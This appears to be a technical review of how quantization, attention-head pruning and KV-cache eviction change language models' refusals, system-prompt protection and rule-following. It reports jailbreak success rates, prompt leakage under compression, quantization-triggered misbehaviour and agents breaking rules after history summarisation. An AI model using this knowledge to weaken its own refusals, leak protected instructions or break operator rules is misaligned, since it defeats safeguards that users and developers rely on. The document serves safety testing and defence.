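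In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to repair a model that has lost refusals through harmful fine-tuning. They adjust the rounding so that hidden states on harmless prompts stay the same, while those on harmful prompts move to one side of a boundary that a probe learned from the original chat model. With 8-bit weights and activations, Llama 2 7B Chat's average rate of harmful answers was 7.6%, compared with 37.3% without a defence and 12.7% with the best alternative. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than a point. Quantization can also have the opposite effect. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues on models deliberately built to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized.

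### Checking a quantized copy

No measurement so far predicts which quantized copies will refuse differently, so the evidence supports testing each copy on the same prompts as the original and comparing their refusals. The prompts should include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful. Without the harmless requests, Llama's 4-bit copy would have just looked safer than the original.

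The important measure is the net change between compliance and refusal. On the jailbreak prompts, 54 of Llama's replies changed from compliance to refusal and 13 changed the other way, a net change of 41 out of 400 toward refusal. Running an 8-bit copy on the same prompts shows how much the labels change when rounding has almost no effect. The 8-bit copy is also the safer choice where memory allows, since Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit copy after correcting for the number of tests.

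Perplexity can't replace this comparison. With half the real rounding error, Llama predicted text almost exactly as well as before but complied 5.8 percentage points less often. Kadadekar proposes a quicker screen that looks for changes in how refusals begin. It flagged all ten dangerous copies, but its thresholds were set using the same models, and it still requires replies to harmful prompts.

The test must also use the exact file that people will run. Kaya's default and AWQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B both use 4.5 bits per weight, but their compliance rates on the same jailbreak prompts differed by about 11 points.

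## Pruning heads and discarding cached tokens

Quantization keeps every part of a model but stores it less precisely. Engineers can also prune weights and attention heads or discard tokens from the KV cache. Attention sinks make it harder to tell what the model can do without. A head that attends mostly to a sink looks useless, but it may matter on other inputs. Many models also break down without their sink tokens, even though those tokens have almost no content.

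### Why a head that attends to a sink looks removable

Pruning a weight means setting it to zero. Wanda, a common method, runs sample text through the model and scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.01 on an outlier channel with inputs around 100 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 on a channel with inputs around 1 scores 0.5. Wanda therefore tends to keep the weights that multiply outliers.

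Pruning a head sets its output to zero. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to a sink whose value vector has a length of 0.1, and the remaining 5% to tokens whose value vectors have a length of 2. Its output has a length of at most 0.095 + 0.1, or about 0.2. The output of a head that attends only to the ordinary tokens could have a length of up to 2, about ten times as much, so deleting the first head seems likely to have little effect.

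Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. One method scores each head by its average attention to the first token. Another uses the average length of the head's output vector, divided by the average for its layer. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero while each model answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and recorded how many heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

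| Model | Heads removed, chosen by attention to the first token | Heads removed, chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The size of a head's output relative to its layer was the best score in 8 of the 14 models. Attention to the sink is a poorer guide because a head can attend heavily to the first token and still add something useful with the rest of its attention. A head can also have a very small output without a first-token sink if it attends to several tokens with small value vectors.

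Sink attention also depends heavily on the text. To label 15% of OLMo 2 7B Instruct's heads as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold for first-token attention at 8% on MMLU and 27% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The selected heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. A head that gives the first token 8% of its attention gives most of it to other tokens, so this model's poor result may partly be because it has few strong first-token sinks.

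### Dormant on ordinary text, active on harmful requests

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to remove afresh for each input, so their results don't show that engineers can permanently delete 12% of a model's heads. If a head had a large output on a harmful request, their best score would keep it for that request. Permanent pruning lacks this safeguard because engineers choose the heads once, usually based on ordinary text.

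Suppose a head's output has a length of 0.1 on ordinary text and 3 on harmful requests, and an engineer deletes heads that average less than 0.5. If one sample in a thousand is a harmful request, the head averages 0.103 and the engineer deletes it. The engineer would keep the head only if harmful requests made up at least about 14% of the samples. The pruned model would behave almost normally on general tests, but it would lose whatever the head contributed to refusal.

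Pruning heads that look inactive on ordinary text could plausibly remove heads that matter for harmful requests. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* found a head in Llama 2 7B that matters for code but hardly at all for Wikipedia articles. A safer rule would score heads separately on ordinary text, harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful, and keep any head that is active on at least one of them.

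Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that fine-tuning barely changed how each score was distributed across a model's heads. This doesn't rule out changes to the heads that matter for refusal, because the distribution would look the same if one head became dormant and another became active.

### How few heads refusal depends on

The risk is greater if refusal depends on only a few heads. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled individual heads in Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, another chat model built on Llama 2. Disabling the most influential head for each request made Llama 2 comply with many more harmful requests. The important heads in the two models overlapped, so some may get their role from the base model rather than from later training.

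Zhou and colleagues disabled attention heads in two ways. One method shrinks a head's values so that it adds almost nothing, much like pruning. The other flattens the head's attention so that it weights every token up to the current one equally. Flattening consistently weakened refusal more than shrinking the values did.

Attention sinks could explain this. If a head normally gives a sink 90% of its attention in a 50-token prompt, flattening cuts the sink's share to 2%. The head then adds an average of all the tokens' values to the residual stream, which it normally wouldn't do. Some of the lost refusals could come from this addition rather than from missing safety information, in which case pruning the same head would reduce refusals less. Measuring the head's attention to the sink before flattening would help test this.

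In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar concentration in four chat models with roughly 800 to 1,000 heads each. They ranked heads by how much of their output at the last prompt token lay along the refusal direction. Disabling a modest number of the highest-ranked heads greatly increased harmful replies. Disabling around 200 made replies very short or incoherent, so only the results from disabling fewer heads are useful evidence about refusal.

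Huang and colleagues' highest-ranked heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found important heads mainly in early layers. The difference in methods may explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues' score measures what a head itself writes along the refusal direction, so it can miss an early head that only supplies information to later blocks.

By this score, a refusal head has a substantial output on harmful requests, so on those requests it can't be giving nearly all its attention to a sink that adds almost nothing to its output. It might still do so on ordinary text, and pruning it would then be dangerous. Neither Sandoval-Segura and colleagues nor the two studies of refusal heads report how many heads are dominated by a sink on ordinary text and also matter for refusal.

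In a model with 1,024 heads, if 102 are sink-dominated on ordinary text and 50 matter for refusal, about 5 would be in both groups by chance. A much larger overlap would mean that pruning heads by sink attention would be especially likely to damage refusal. Researchers should compare the overlap with chance layer by layer, since both kinds of head may be more common at certain depths.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

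Huang and colleagues also propose a defence that makes refusal less dependent on a few heads. They fine-tuned each model on its own replies to 256 harmful instructions. During this training, they switched off each head in every layer with a 50% chance and doubled the outputs of the remaining heads to compensate, so the model had to learn to refuse with many different sets of heads. Harmless instructions, with all heads switched on, made up 80% of the training objective and helped preserve the model's other abilities.

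The table shows the percentage of harmful replies under four jailbreak methods, before and after this training.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

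MMLU accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful changed by at most 2.4 points and fell in three of the four models, so the models had not simply become more cautious. However, the table compares the trained models only with the originals. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from spreading refusal over more heads would require a comparison with a model given the same extra training without switching heads off.

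When Huang and colleagues disabled the highest-ranked heads again, harmful replies increased much more gradually than before. Models trained this way should therefore keep more of their refusals after head pruning, although Huang and colleagues didn't test pruning done for efficiency.

### When pruning weights removes sinks

Pruning individual weights can remove attention sinks without deleting any heads. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the "catch, tag, release" mechanism, compressed Phi-3 Medium by 50% with three methods. Wanda and SparseGPT only delete or adjust individual weights. OATS also keeps a low-rank term:

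*W ≈ S + UVᵀ*

*S* is a matrix of mostly zeros, and *U* and *V* are narrow matrices whose product captures a few patterns that extend across all of *W*. This product could be enough to preserve a sink, because sink keys occupy only one or two dimensions.

In one head of layer 36, the models pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT lost a sink that the OATS model kept. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the low-rank terms from the OATS model's query, key and value matrices in layer 2, the sinks disappeared from the head they examined in that layer. This is good evidence that the low-rank terms maintained those sinks, though it covers only a few heads in one model.

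They then tested the three compressed models on MMLU with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy was similar with no examples, but the OATS model outperformed the other two as the number of examples grew, and the SparseGPT model got no benefit from them. Zhang and colleagues think the lost sinks had helped the model tell one example from the next, but the low-rank terms in OATS also preserve much besides the sinks, which could explain the difference.

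This comparison measured accuracy, not refusal. The same three models would suit a refusal test because they perform about equally well without examples. If the OATS model refused harmful requests more often than the other two, researchers could delete only the low-rank terms that maintain particular sinks and check whether refusals fell.

### Why the first tokens must stay in the cache

The KV cache grows with every token, so in long conversations engineers often discard some of the stored keys and values, a practice called eviction. The simplest policy keeps only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 that this fails as soon as the first tokens drop out, and proposed StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones. They measured perplexity on a 65,000-token book with Llama 2 13B:

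| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

When the sink token is removed, its share of attention goes to the remaining tokens, so heads that should output almost nothing produce large outputs that the model was not trained to handle.

Replacing the first tokens with line breaks barely worsened the model's text prediction, so the meaning of those tokens hardly matters for that task. Nobody appears to have repeated this substitution in a chat model and counted refusals. If refusals fell while perplexity stayed the same, refusal would depend on the particular constant that the usual first tokens add to the model's activations.

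StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens, which in Llama 3's chat format are the BOS token, a start-of-header marker, the word "system" and an end-of-header marker. With a 300-token system prompt and a cache of 1,024 tokens, it will eventually discard every word of the developer's instructions. The model will still write fluently because the sink tokens stay in the cache. The instructions may still have some influence for a while through recent tokens that attended to them before they were discarded.

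Preserving even general ability can require keeping more than four early tokens. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (Garcia, 2026) tested eviction on questions about documents of roughly 1,900 tokens. With a 256-token cache and a StreamingLLM-style policy, Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.027 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.315 with the full cache. Reserving 10% of the cache (26 tokens) for each end of the text restored 79% to 92% of full-cache quality across the policies tested.

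In Garcia's pilot measurement, the first token received about 75% of the attention to earlier text, while other tokens near the two ends received less than an even share. Policies that rank tokens by attention therefore keep the first token, which is the attention sink, and discard its neighbours. Those neighbours can include instructions, so a high attention score is a poor test of whether a token matters for safety.

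### Instructions lost while the sinks remain

*No Token Left Behind* (2024) warned early on that discarding cached tokens can remove safety instructions from a system prompt and lead to harmful replies. It proposed storing less important tokens at low precision instead.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, measured this kind of loss in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B under five eviction policies. Each system prompt had a task instruction, such as a formatting rule, and an instruction not to reveal the prompt. They compressed only the system prompt, then either gave the model a normal request or asked it to repeat its instructions.

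When the instruction protecting the prompt came first, the models mostly kept following the task instruction even under heavy compression, but they began to reveal the prompt soon after compression increased. Testing only ordinary tasks would therefore have missed the leakage. Leakage fell again at the highest compression levels only because too little of the prompt was left to repeat.

Suppose a 40-token protective instruction precedes a 60-token task instruction, and the cache keeps 50 of the 100 tokens. StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 and the last 46, which is a tenth of the protective instruction and about three quarters of the task instruction. Putting the protective instruction last reduced this bias, but compliance with the task instruction then fell quickly.

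StreamingLLM always keeps the first few tokens, so the sinks were still there when the protective instruction stopped working. Those tokens evidently didn't hold a usable copy of the instruction, which is expected because the causal mask prevents them from attending to later tokens.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One protects a key phrase of the instruction from eviction, and the other keeps the same fraction of each instruction (20 and 30 tokens in the example). They scored each remedy by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage. Keeping equal fractions improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen, but it improved the other four policies by no more than 0.05. Equal fractions are not enough if a policy keeps the wrong words. One policy, K-Norm, already discarded the two instructions at similar rates, and leakage was still high.

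*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested compliance with harmful requests, rather than leakage, in Llama 3.1 8B, using an eviction method that passes only 25% of tokens to the later layers. The success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6% for jailbreaks generated by the same model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for those generated by another model.

Ni and Lao suggest that a jailbreak's framing attracts attention, so the eviction method discards the harmful words and leaves later layers too little evidence to trigger a refusal. The results of their defence fit this explanation poorly. The defence computes a harm direction from the keys at one layer and makes tokens that score high on it more likely to be discarded. This cut the jailbreak success rate from 68% to 13%, while average performance on long texts fell by about one point. If missing harmful words caused compliance, discarding more of them should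 have raised the success rate. Perhaps the defence works because the model can't answer a request once the tokens that show what it is about are gone.

They also counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the successes may be harmless or garbled replies. The defence never penalises the first four positions, because discarding sinks would make the output collapse. This exemption isn't evidence that those positions hold safety information.

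### Trained refusals and written rules

Evicting cached tokens is less likely to damage refusals that a model learned in training than rules that exist only in the prompt. The trained behaviour is in the weights. If a new request is short, it and the closing template are also among the most recent tokens, which StreamingLLM keeps.

Tests of agents that summarise their own history show the same division, although summarising replaces the text itself rather than deleting keys and values. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders, let them work, summarised the history and then asked for something the rules forbade. Violations rose from 0% to 30%. The increase was 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules but only 6 for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing private data. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*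 (2026) reports a similar imbalance in real coding sessions, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

In a smaller test by Chen with three models, violations of company rules rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, but did not rise when it was in a system message that the software preserved. Reinserting the rule after every summary, which took about 47 tokens, also brought violations back to zero.
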